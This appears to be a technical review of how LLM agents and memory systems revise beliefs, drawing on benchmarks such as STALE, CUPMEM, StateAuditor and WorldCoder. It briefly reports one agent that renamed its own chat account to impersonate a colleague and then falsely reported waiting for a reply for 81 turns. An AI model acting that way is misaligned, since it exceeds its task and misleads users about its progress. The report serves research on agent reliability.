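Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, and later studies mostly find overreaction. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models a series of coin flips. The smaller models changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones often pushed them too far towards 0 or 1. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that every model tested on biochemical search tasks overreacted to new data, although later changes were closer to the right size.

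In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 published experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time. But by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, they did no better than always answering 50 per cent. Their probabilities were generally too low. Half of the benchmark's hypotheses are true, which the models were not told, and telling them to start from 50 per cent helped a little.

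Training helped much more. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with the reward 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A model maximises this reward by stating the probability it should hold. Before training, the Qwen model's changes of belief were about eight times too large, and afterwards they were close to the right size.

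The strongest models can do the arithmetic almost perfectly when given the numbers. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports from two sources, along with the starting probability, the reliability of each report, and how far reports from one source shared their errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but three of their 5,952 attempts. When the prompt described the shared errors only in words, they came that close in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively. They could hardly have matched the exact answer every time without a number for the shared errors, but an agent's memory rarely contains such numbers.

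Agreeing reports should change a stored belief less when they share errors. In this experiment, three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 if the errors were mildly correlated, and only one if they were fully shared. Noisy-OR always assumes that the errors are unrelated. Suppose the coding agent retries its upload with the same expired token and records each of three failures as evidence of strength 0.7 for a size limit. BeliefMem then raises the probability of a size limit to 0.97, even though the three failures have one cause and should count roughly once.

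A flat rule to count each source once can help or hurt. It reduced the error of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when reports shared most of their errors. When the reports were independent, it made Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worse, because they followed the rule and discarded good evidence.

### The evidence behind a probability

Even a correct probability omits how much evidence it rests on, which the next update needs. An observer with no prior opinion expects heads with probability 0.5 after one head in two coin tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51. A note that reads "10 MB limit: 0.5" could likewise rest on little evidence or a lot.

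Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how much weight models give to earlier evidence when new evidence arrives. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written-out record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of its counts. They then added new tosses and measured how many tosses the earlier evidence counted for, which should be 64 in both cases. The record counted for between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary for between 9 and 151. Larger models were no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned before answering and wrote out the counts as they went, both forms counted for 58 to 67 tosses.

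A memory that reduces a week of upload results to one probability can make the agent revise its beliefs far too little or far too much. Storing the counts, such as "three of three large uploads failed, all with the same token", is safer if the model uses them in its reasoning. A program outside the model can also calculate the degree of confidence, as Nous does.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, store the amount of evidence as part of the belief. They represent a memory's usefulness as a Beta distribution, which has one parameter for favourable evidence and one for unfavourable. If both start at 1, a memory that has helped once in one attempt has an expected usefulness of 0.67 with a wide spread, and one that has helped 97 times in 100 has 0.96 with a narrow spread. A small model predicts the two parameters from the task and the memory, and learns by comparing results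 with and without each memory.

This measures a rule's usefulness, which can differ from its truth. If large files now upload whole, the rule "split large files first" doesn't affect whether the task succeeds, and the comparison counts it as neutral. But the training target also gives credit for success itself, so the unnecessary rule still scores above one half.

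## Whether a corrected belief changes what the agent does

Whether a memory system overwrites notes, follows links between them or stores probabilities, a model eventually has to compare new information with old and decide what the new information changes, so the revision is only as good as that judgement. Even a sound correction achieves nothing if the agent doesn't act on it, for example if the coding agent keeps splitting files.

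### How models revise beliefs within a prompt

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests seven models against the AGM postulates on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven usually satisfied Success and Consistency, meaning they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and a requirement the benchmark calls Preservation, under which beliefs unrelated to the new information should be kept.

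The AGM postulates cover one change at a time, so the benchmark uses further rules devised by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl for sequences of changes. Over several revisions, the models both kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. This matters for memory managers, which may edit the same store after every session.

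Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, separate three abilities: changing a belief when the evidence changes, keeping it when the evidence does not, and ignoring remarks that are not evidence. In one test, a hidden rule labels triples of numbers "yes" or "no", and the model has to list every candidate rule that still fits. If two candidates are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the triple [3, 8, 1] gets a "yes", the model should drop the first rule. If a correction later changes that label to "no", the model should drop the second rule and bring back the first. The other test works the same way but asks for possible faults in an electrical circuit. A program computes the right list at every turn, so the scores don't depend on a judge.

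The table shows the percentage of rule-finding cases that Qwen3.5-9B failed. A case counts as failed if the model makes the mistake in any of several runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

| | Should have kept its list | Should have changed it | Should have ignored a remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| With instructions for tracking beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
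| After training on circuit faults | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |
| After training on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |

The instructions told the model to re-evaluate every candidate after a correction, yet it handled corrections worse with them than without. Reinforcement learning worked much better. The reward was the overlap between the model's list B and the correct list B*:

R = |B ∩ B*| / |B ∪ B*|

Training on one task helped considerably with the other, which is more transfer than fine-tuning achieved in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. It also helped the model ignore irrelevant remarks, although no training example contained any. (That last column rests on only 43 cases.)

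Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rank all the candidates. An untrained model sometimes ranked a correct candidate first but still left it out of its list. So a model can favour a hypothesis when asked one way and omit it when asked another, even within a single conversation.

### Right answers after wrong evidence

An agent can also get the right answer without any visible revision. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers took runs in which agents had answered HotpotQA questions correctly, replaced one important tool result in each with a bad one, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. This produced 3,175 altered runs across three models and six kinds of bad result. Of the runs they judged, 87.5 per cent still ended with the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78 per cent.

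Most of these recoveries were silent. In 54.8 per cent of the judged runs, the agent answered correctly without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed results that were missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually missed false results that were fluently written.

A silent recovery is hard to interpret. Suppose a false search result gives the wrong birthplace for a film director, and the agent goes on to name the right one. It may have found a better source and rejected the false result without saying so. It may have known the answer from training and never relied on the search. Or it may have used the last thing it read, and would repeat the false birthplace if a different question depended on it. The final answer is the same in each case, but only the first is a revision. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking a second question that depends on the false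 claim, or by reading the notes the agent writes after the task. The third case is the most worrying for an agent with a memory, because a scaffold that saves facts from successful runs could save the false one too.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar blind spot in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems 26.8 per cent of the time when there were none, so the 58.8 per cent figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values. A prompt that asked for a check after every tool call didn't close the gap.

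An agent may not keep a corrected belief. In one case from *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, the agent called a tool again and received the correct value in place of a corrupted one, but then overwrote the correct value in its later reasoning.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations had contained evidence of the mistake.

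Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the mistaken state. Because the study covered only failures, it doesn't measure how often agents use contrary evidence successfully, and the systems are fairly old. Agents doing scientific research also sometimes notice an anomaly and carry on regardless.

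### Changes that nobody announces

The benchmark *STALE*, which supplied the earlier LightMem example, tests whether an assistant's behaviour follows from what it has learned about a user. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, reports breaking a leg while playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should affect the assistant's advice about commuting.

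The benchmark calls this an implicit conflict. If an old message supports a belief v, a new message m conflicts with it implicitly when

m, W ⊨ ¬v

where W is ordinary knowledge about the world, and no message has stated outright that v no longer holds. There are two kinds:

- In a direct conflict, the new message implies a different value for the same attribute. A user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment.
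- In a propagated conflict, the new message changes one attribute, and this has consequences for another. The broken leg changes the user's health and therefore the commute.

For the coding agent, "I sent a 60 MB video through the upload service this morning" would conflict directly with the 10 MB limit. "We now use our own file server" would make the limit irrelevant by propagation. The news about the expired token creates neither kind of conflict, because it doesn't imply that the limit is false. STALE therefore tests how well a system updates beliefs that were once true, and its results don't cover contraction.

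The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each kind. Language models wrote them, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Each scenario sits in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long, with one message that establishes the old belief and one that undermines it. The system then answers three separate questions:

1. A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
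2. A loaded question takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
3. An open request mentions neither message but depends on the new situation, such as how to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow.

A smaller Gemini model judged the answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 95.8 per cent of 240 answers, and when it was wrong, it had usually rejected a good answer.

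### Knowing when asked, and acting when not asked

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with direct conflicts before the slash and propagated conflicts after it. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Open request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
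| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| With LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| With Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| With CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

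Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models without a memory system. It recognised the change 92 per cent of the time when asked outright about a direct conflict, but when the question assumed the old fact, it objected or mentioned the new situation only 30 per cent of the time. Gemini could evidently work out that the user had moved, but often didn't unless the question prompted it.

Some of the failures on loaded questions are defensible. The question is the most recent message in the history, and it presupposes the old belief. Under the Success postulate, an agent should accept what it has just learned, and a broken leg does heal. But the judge was told to pass any answer that acknowledged the new situation, so an assistant could have passed by writing the maintenance plan and asking whether the leg was better. Most systems did this less than 5 per cent of the time.

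Memory systems generally did not help. Zep, A-MEM, Mem0 and LiCoMemory all averaged between 5 and 9 per cent, slightly below GPT-4o-mini on its own. The comparison is a little unfair to them. The full history was too long for GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers removed irrelevant sessions for the plain model and always kept the two that mattered, while the memory systems had to find those two themselves.

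The researchers also examined which text two Qwen models attended to. When the models read the question, they attended to both the old session and the new one. When they read the new session, they attended to the old one hardly more than to an unrelated session next to it. This suggests that the models did little to reconcile the two sessions before the question arrived, although attention patterns do not prove what caused an answer. If so, a model that reads its whole history has to work out the current situation again for every question, and the wording of the question influences whether it succeeds.

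### Retrieved but not used

LightMem did best of the existing memory systems, so the researchers examined its failures more closely by checking whether the new evidence was among the 20 memories it retrieved for each question.

| | Direct question | Loaded question | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
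| Wrong answer despite new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

Poor ranking explains part of this, since the old evidence nearly always came first when the question mentioned the old belief. It can't explain the errors on open requests, where the old evidence came first only a quarter of the time but most answers were still wrong.

The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence, a step in which it compares each new entry with the three most similar old ones. The old evidence was among those three in 60.5 per cent of cases, but LightMem marked it for an update in only 3.3 per cent of those. Multiplying the two rates suggests that it marked the outdated belief in roughly 2 per cent of all cases. Without an update, both the old and new evidence stayed in memory, much as they would in a store that only adds notes.

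In one scenario, the user had been sealing windows against coastal damp. The user later described sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the irrigation for agave plants, which suggests a desert climate. When asked what to prioritise around the house in the current climate, the system retrieved both memories but still recommended sealing the windows.

LightMem did better with a user who used to see friends twice a week but now worked night shifts and had one free evening. When the user asked about committing to regular sessions on Tuesdays and Thursdays, the system advised against it based on the new schedule. But it failed when the user asked it to plan two evenings with friends, a request that assumed the old schedule still held. LightMem's store was the same both times, so whether the system acted on the new belief depended on the question.

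### CUPMEM: deciding when the evidence arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, decides which old beliefs to retire when new evidence arrives. It files each belief in a slot, such as "current commute mode", within one of ten areas of a person's life. Some slots normally hold one current value, while others can hold several. The system works in three stages:

1. Search. A model predicts which parts of the user's life a new message could affect. The program collects old beliefs from the slots the message touches directly, from the predicted areas, and from a limited search of everything else. A broken leg is filed under health, but it also brings up beliefs about transport.
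2. Judgement. A model decides whether to keep each old belief, retire it, replace it, or mark the slot as "unknown". Retired beliefs stay in the store as history.
3. Restricted reading. When a question arrives, the program works out what it presupposes and checks this against the store. The model receives active beliefs as current and retired ones only as history. If the question depends on a retired belief, the program blocks that assumption.

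The "unknown" mark performs a contraction, an operation that most of the memory systems described earlier lack. It applies when an old belief is no longer safe to use but the evidence does not establish a replacement. In principle, this is what the coding agent needs after the news about the token. But CUPMEM's slots describe a user's health, home, work and so on, and none would hold the upload limit of a web service, so somebody would have to write a new set for a coding agent.

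CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, higher than much stronger models that read the whole history. Scores improved most on loaded questions, rising from zero to 78 per cent for direct conflicts and to 75 per cent for propagated ones. CUPMEM cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem.

On open requests, though, it reached only 32 and 43 per cent, well below Gemini's 71 and 55. The third stage probably explains some of this. A loaded question contains the belief that the program has to check, but a request for the best way to get to a meeting doesn't mention bicycles, so the program has to guess which of the user's circumstances matter. GPT-4o-mini is also weak at planning, and a better model might get better results from the same store. The researchers designed CUPMEM after diagnosing LightMem's failures on this benchmark, so its results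 elsewhere could well be lower, although they set its slots without using the test scenarios.

### Operative context

*Operative Contexts* distinguishes the information an agent has stored from its operative context, the information that guides its behaviour. The paper uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where an agent acts on the wrong information and the user cannot see this. It proposes testing whether agents handle conflicting memories, use each memory only in the situations it applies to, choose the memories a task requires and preserve uncertainty.

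Correcting a belief in the memory store changes the information available to the agent, but it changes the information the agent acts on only if the retrieval software applies the correction and the model then relies on it.

A correction can be stored without reaching the agent. Graphiti, the open-source library behind Zep, marks an old fact as invalid when it stores a conflicting one, but Murshed found that its default search ignores the mark. The agent would keep receiving the old fact as if it were current, even though a developer who inspected the store would see a correct revision.

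*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 test episodes in which the memories given to the agent included the correct, latest value. The agent acted on that value in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this. When a task involved several facts, agents given a complete transcript also ignored up to half of those they had. A benchmark that checks only whether the memory system finds the right fact would have counted all 55 episodes as successes.

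### Checking an answer for outdated assumptions

If a model doesn't reliably act on new information, a scaffold can check its answers before the user sees them. The obvious check lists the claims in an answer and compares them with memory. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, explain that this misses many mistakes because an answer can rely on an outdated belief without stating it. For example, a weekend plan can depend on the user living in Seattle without mentioning Seattle.

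Sun and He define an answer as dependent on an attribute, such as the user's city, if changing the attribute's value would change the substance of the answer, whether or not the answer mentions it. This resembles the test for revision described at the start, which compares what an agent does with and without the evidence. Testing every attribute this way would take a lot of computation, so they have a model estimate the result.

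The first test used the obvious check, with GPT-5.5, on answers to STALE's three kinds of question. The check found the outdated assumption in 88 per cent of answers to direct questions and in every answer to a loaded question, but in only 38 per cent of answers to open requests. Showing GPT-5.5 examples or having it reason step by step lowered the figure for open requests to 13 per cent.

Their system, StateAuditor, adds a check in the other direction. It builds a dated record of the user's circumstances, then checks whether the draft answer fits each current value. In the latest version, a model also identifies possible changes in those circumstances, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and quotes the evidence for the old and new values. A program confirms that each quotation matches a single stored entry and that the new evidence is later than the old. If the draft relies on the old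 value, a model rewrites the draft.

With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the results on STALE were as follows, again with direct conflicts first.

| | Direct question | Loaded question | Open request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 61.5 / 29.0 | 21.5 / 12.5 | 63.5 / 49.0 | 39.5 |
| Earlier StateAuditor | 79.5 / 67.5 | 74.5 / 57.5 | 72.5 / 60.0 | 68.6 |
| Latest version | 80.0 / 63.0 | 80.5 / 62.0 | 80.5 / 75.5 | 73.6 |

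Claude Sonnet 5 received a short selection from the history, and GPT-5.5 judged the answers, so Claude's 39.5 per cent is not comparable with Gemini's 55.2. Surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that, without the check, Claude did better on open requests than on direct questions, especially for propagated conflicts. If models could always report a change when asked but failed to act on it, they would score higher on the direct questions. Behaving as if something has changed and recognising the change when asked seem to be partly separate abilities, and a system can be better at either one.

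Most of the improvement came from the earlier version, and nearly all of the latest version's further gain came from the proposed changes. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, averaged 69.2 per cent.

An auditor that looks for outdated assumptions will also flag some answers that contain none. In cases where nothing had changed, the latest version rewrote about 80 per cent of answers, usually by adding a question to the user, and models used as reviewers rated most of these questions unnecessary. A variant that rewrote an answer only to repair an outdated assumption altered 3 per cent of answers in those cases and still averaged 72.3 on STALE. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, neither the full system nor a version with an extra check on meaning produced a reliable gain.

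Like self-critique, StateAuditor is limited because it corrects answers without changing the memory store. Each new answer needs the same check, which adds about five seconds.

### Do newer models use old memories less?

Another benchmark, Memora, deducts points when an answer relies on information that the user has since changed or withdrawn. Its simulated users, described in Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, change their preferences and plans over weeks or months. A typical question about a three-month history requires evidence from about 28 sessions, with about 15 updates or deletions.

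All six memory systems tested lost more points for outdated information over three months than over one week. LangMem's penalty, for example, rose from 23.0 to 43.4 on a scale of 300. Models without a memory system usually had smaller penalties over longer periods, but only because the older sessions no longer fitted in the context window. Forgetting at random lowers the penalty just as good revision does, so the penalty has to be read alongside the score for remembering current facts.

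Genies later tested newer models on one of the ten simulated users. On remembering current facts over three months, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 22 and 25 out of 100. On recommendations over the same period, where a rough idea of the user's preferences is often enough, they scored between 49 and 73. One simulated user is too few to rank the models, but the low scores for remembering make it unlikely that newer models had solved the problem by then. In an earlier review of 75 errors, 64 per cent of the bad recommendations came from failing to forget an outdated preference.

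### Changing without evidence

Changed behaviour is a poor sign of revision if the agent's behaviour would have changed anyway. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, in which a person changes their belief because of new evidence, from drift, in which their view shifts because a model keeps nudging it. The benchmark tests how well a model tracks users' beliefs. It has 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products, and the model has to estimate what the user believes after each session.

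One of their measures captures the distinction well:

ESI = (share of sessions with new evidence in which the estimate moved) − (share of sessions without it in which the estimate moved)

A model that changes its estimate only when there is evidence scores 1, and one that changes it equally often with or without evidence scores 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42 when they could retrieve earlier sessions.

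Myakala and colleagues also report that models such as GPT-4o that follow real changes of mind are worse at resisting drift. That conclusion is doubtful because they measure resistance only in sessions without new evidence, and they subtract points when the model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's recorded belief. If the user's belief doesn't move at all, the formula gives a perfect score however far the estimate moves. If the belief moves slightly, a model that follows it accurately loses points, so a model that tracks beliefs well could score badly on resistance. This flaw also weakens their finding that retrieval helps models follow revisions but hardly affects drift. Because the models read finished conversations, the experiment could not show them influencing users' beliefs.

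Xu and colleagues provide better evidence of drift in a model's own beliefs. To their number and circuit tests, they added remarks that agreed with the model's current answer, appealed to authority, or applied time pressure and emotion, all without changing the evidence. Appeals to authority did the most damage. The researchers counted a failure only when the model had answered correctly without the remark, so the remark is the most likely cause of the change, although some variation between runs could have contributed.

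Drift can even improve an agent's behaviour. Suppose a coding agent stops splitting files because a user has complained several times about receiving them in pieces, and the uploads now succeed. The agent may still believe in the 10 MB limit, since the complaints are no evidence about it, but an observer might conclude that it has given up that belief. If the next upload fails because another token has expired, the agent may well blame the file's size again.

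## Building a model of the environment and testing it

An agent that stops splitting files because a user complained still doesn't know what makes an upload fail. Its notes record file sizes, tokens and past failures separately. A world model would connect them, so the agent could predict what would happen if it sent a 40 MB file with a fresh token, even if it had never done so.

### What a world model must do

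Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply it to a model that evaluates whether an agent's next step will help with its task but doesn't predict observations.

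To support belief revision, a world model has to predict the results of actions the agent has not tried. Its parts also have to fit together, so that changing one rule changes every prediction that depends on it. And when the model is wrong, a failed prediction should reveal the error.

| | Memory store | List of lessons | Executable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts untried actions | No, it records what happened | Only where a rule happens to apply | Yes, for every case the code covers |
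| Fits together | Contradictory notes can coexist | Rules can conflict, and a deleted rule can leave others that rested on it | A changed rule changes all later predictions |
| Fails visibly | Makes no prediction to check | "Split large files first" predicts very little | Each run gives an exact prediction to compare with the result |

A language model that reads the notes can supply the missing predictions. But the agent or a developer can compare a prediction with what happened only if the model writes it down before acting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between LLMs that simulate the world themselves and LLMs that build a simulation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people and programs can inspect, replay and verify a simulation written as code.

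### WorldCoder: writing the rules as a program

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write the rules of simple grid games in Python. The program has two parts. A transition function T takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and a reward function R determines whether the agent has reached its goal. The agent works in a loop:

1. Explore. It tries some actions and records each transition: the state before, the action, the state after and any reward.
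2. Write. GPT-4 writes a program to explain the record.
3. Compare. The scaffold runs the program on every recorded transition and looks for predictions that differ from what happened.
4. Repair. GPT-4 edits the program until it reproduces the whole record.
5. Imagine. If no sequence of actions leads to the goal according to the program, GPT-4 has to add plausible rules for untried actions until one does.
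6. Plan. A search algorithm finds a route to the goal inside the program, and the agent follows it. If an action has an unexpected result, the agent returns to step 3.

Tang and colleagues call step 5 "optimism under uncertainty". It gives the agent a reason to test a guess, because the plan depends on that guess.

One of the games asks the agent to fetch a box from behind a locked door. At first the program covered only turning left and right. To make the goal reachable, GPT-4 imagined a rule for moving forward, under which only walls block the way. In simplified form, the rule and its repair look like this:

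```
# imagined rule
if action == "forward" and ahead != "wall":
    position = square_ahead

# repaired rule
if action == "forward" and ahead not in ["wall", "locked door"]:
    position = square_ahead
```

The planner used the first version to send the agent straight through the door, and the agent stayed where it was.

| Square ahead | What happened | First rule predicts | Repaired rule predicts |
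|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Agent moved | Moves | Moves |
| Wall | Agent stayed | Stays | Stays |
| Locked door | Agent stayed | Moves (wrong) | Stays |

GPT-4 then guessed that the agent picks up a key by standing on it, and corrected that too. It also found that the agent can't carry two objects and so has to drop the key before taking the box. The agent learned the game in at most 100 actions, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had not learned it after 300 million.

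The repair is a revision in the AGM sense, and it avoids two problems that memory stores have. The planner computes every plan afresh from the current rules, so the plan to walk through the door doesn't need to be withdrawn separately. The comparison in step 3 also keeps GPT-4 from discarding too much. The AGM postulates alone would permit a repair that lost the rule about walls, but that repair would fail on the second row of the table.

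WorldCoder also did well at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It built a usable model from its first 50 actions for about $15, and could then plan without calling GPT-4 again. A ReAct agent, which asked GPT-4 for every move, solved only about 15 per cent of basic levels. GPT-4 had probably read about Sokoban in training, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so the result does not indicate how quickly WorldCoder would learn an unfamiliar game.

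### When the program matches the record and is still wrong

Tang and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, an optimistic agent needs at most |S| × (K + 1) actions to find the correct model. Here |S| is the number of states, and K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one rules out some program that the others allow. With 100 states and a K of 20, the limit is 2,100 actions.

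The argument is that an agent following an optimistic plan either reaches the goal or makes a failed prediction, and that the number of failed predictions is limited. The proof therefore shows that the agent will soon succeed, but not that its model will be correct, because an agent can reach its goal with a model that is wrong about other parts of the environment.

The upload example illustrates this gap. Suppose the coding agent writes its belief as a program in which an upload succeeds if the file is no larger than 10 MB. The program reproduces the failed 12 MB upload and every successful upload of a smaller piece. It also predicts that splitting the file will work, so optimism gives the agent no reason to test the limit.

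The news about the expired token contradicts no recorded transition, so it produces no mismatch either. If the program has no variable for the token's state, it cannot represent the news, and a model would have to add one. The rule "succeeds if the token is valid" would then fit the record as well as the size limit does. To choose between the two explanations, the agent has to send a large file in one piece with a valid token.

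Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, found a similar failure in practice. They gave WorldCoder and five other systems recorded movements of a robot arm with two joints. The programs these systems wrote often predicted single steps well, but all six systems' programs moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, even though the joint angles determine its position. In planning tests with three different LLMs, WorldCoder's programs succeeded 12.8, 49.6 and 12.8 per cent of the time. A program that always predicted no change scored 16.4 per cent.

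Bai and Xiong's system uses an LLM to write six programs with different kinds of law, fits the numbers in each to the data, and keeps the one that best predicts several steps ahead on unseen recordings. This approach reached 84 to 86 per cent when the LLM first wrote its own list of 24 common physical mechanisms. The comparison somewhat favours their system because it used more of the recordings and because WorldCoder, which was designed to choose its own actions, could not do so here. Still, adjusting the numbers can't fix a program that lacks the right mechanism.

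WorldCoder assumes that the world is deterministic, fully observable to the agent, and made up of discrete symbolic states. A coding agent's world fits these assumptions less well. Sun and colleagues argue that predicting search results or terminal output is difficult and of limited value, because the agent can run the command and read the real output. Their model evaluates each proposed step before the agent takes it and rewrites unproductive ones. It raised average scores on six benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. It can correct an agent's unsupported assumptions in the process, but it doesn't produce explicit rules that can be tested.

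### Does a capable agent need the program?

WorldCoder's agent could plan only with its simulator. A current coding agent can reason in text and write a quick script when it needs one, so a permanent simulator may add little. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. It scores higher if it completes levels in few actions compared with first-time human players.

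Rodionov's earlier agent had combined several techniques, so he built four versions that added them one at a time:

- Text: the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- Code: it also maintains a program that simulates the game, and a planner.
- Simplification: between turns, the scaffold also asks the agent to replace special cases with general rules.
- Replay checks: the agent also receives a fixed template for its program and tools for testing it against everything recorded so far.

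All four versions, including the text one, could run Python, so the experiment tests the value of having to maintain a simulator rather than the value of code in general.

The replay check is stricter than a test of single steps. It reconstructs the start of each recorded attempt, feeds the recorded actions to the program one after another, and compares the program's predicted 64 × 64 grid with the real one after every action. Every cell must match. Because the program continues from its own predicted state, an early mistake can make all later predictions wrong. A second tool checks whether the planner can solve completed levels inside the program. The scaffold did not require the agent to run either tool or to fix any problems they revealed.

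Each version played the same 25 public games once with two models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average score out of 100, with computing cost in brackets, in millions of tokens weighted by price.

| | Text | Code | Simplification | Replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high effort | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| gpt-5.4, extra-high effort | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
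| gpt-5.5, high effort | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| gpt-5.5, extra-high effort | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

The version with replay checks came first in every row. If the four versions were equally good, it would do so by luck about once in 256 experiments, so the advantage is probably real, even though some margins are tiny. It also cost the most each time, at 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as text.

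Requiring a program but no checks lowered the score in three of the four rows. Rodionov suggests that writing the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification helped in every case except the weaker model at lower effort, perhaps because that agent kept rearranging rules that were still wrong.

A better model or a higher effort setting often made a larger difference than the choice among the four versions. Averaged over those versions, the score rose from 34.4 in the first row of the table to 72.5 in the last. In one comparison with gpt-5.5, letting the agent think for longer was a far better use of computing power than having it test a simulator. The text version at extra-high effort scored 72.5 using 68 million tokens, while the version with replay checks at high effort scored 65.6 using 205 million.

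The experiment can't show which part of the last version helped. Rodionov introduced the template and diagnostic tools together with the checks, and didn't test a version with checks but no simplification.

### Near-perfect scores, and one game that went wrong

Rodionov then ran the text and replay versions with a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, after some changes to the scaffold.

| gpt-5.6-sol | Text | Replay checks |
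|---|---|---|
| Extra-high effort | 92.34 (32) | 98.97 (91) |
| Maximum effort | 95.97 (31) | 98.77 (103) |

At maximum effort, both versions completed all 183 levels, and the text version used 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong enough model could therefore complete these games without being required to use a simulator. The agent still scored higher with replay checks, and with them it completed every level at the lower effort setting, where the text version left five unsolved.

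Both gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included information about the games. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked web access, but a model might still recognise a game from its pictures. This would not obviously favour any one version, since all of them used the same models. But it could make replay checks look less useful than they are, because a model that learned a game's rules in training has less need to discover them.

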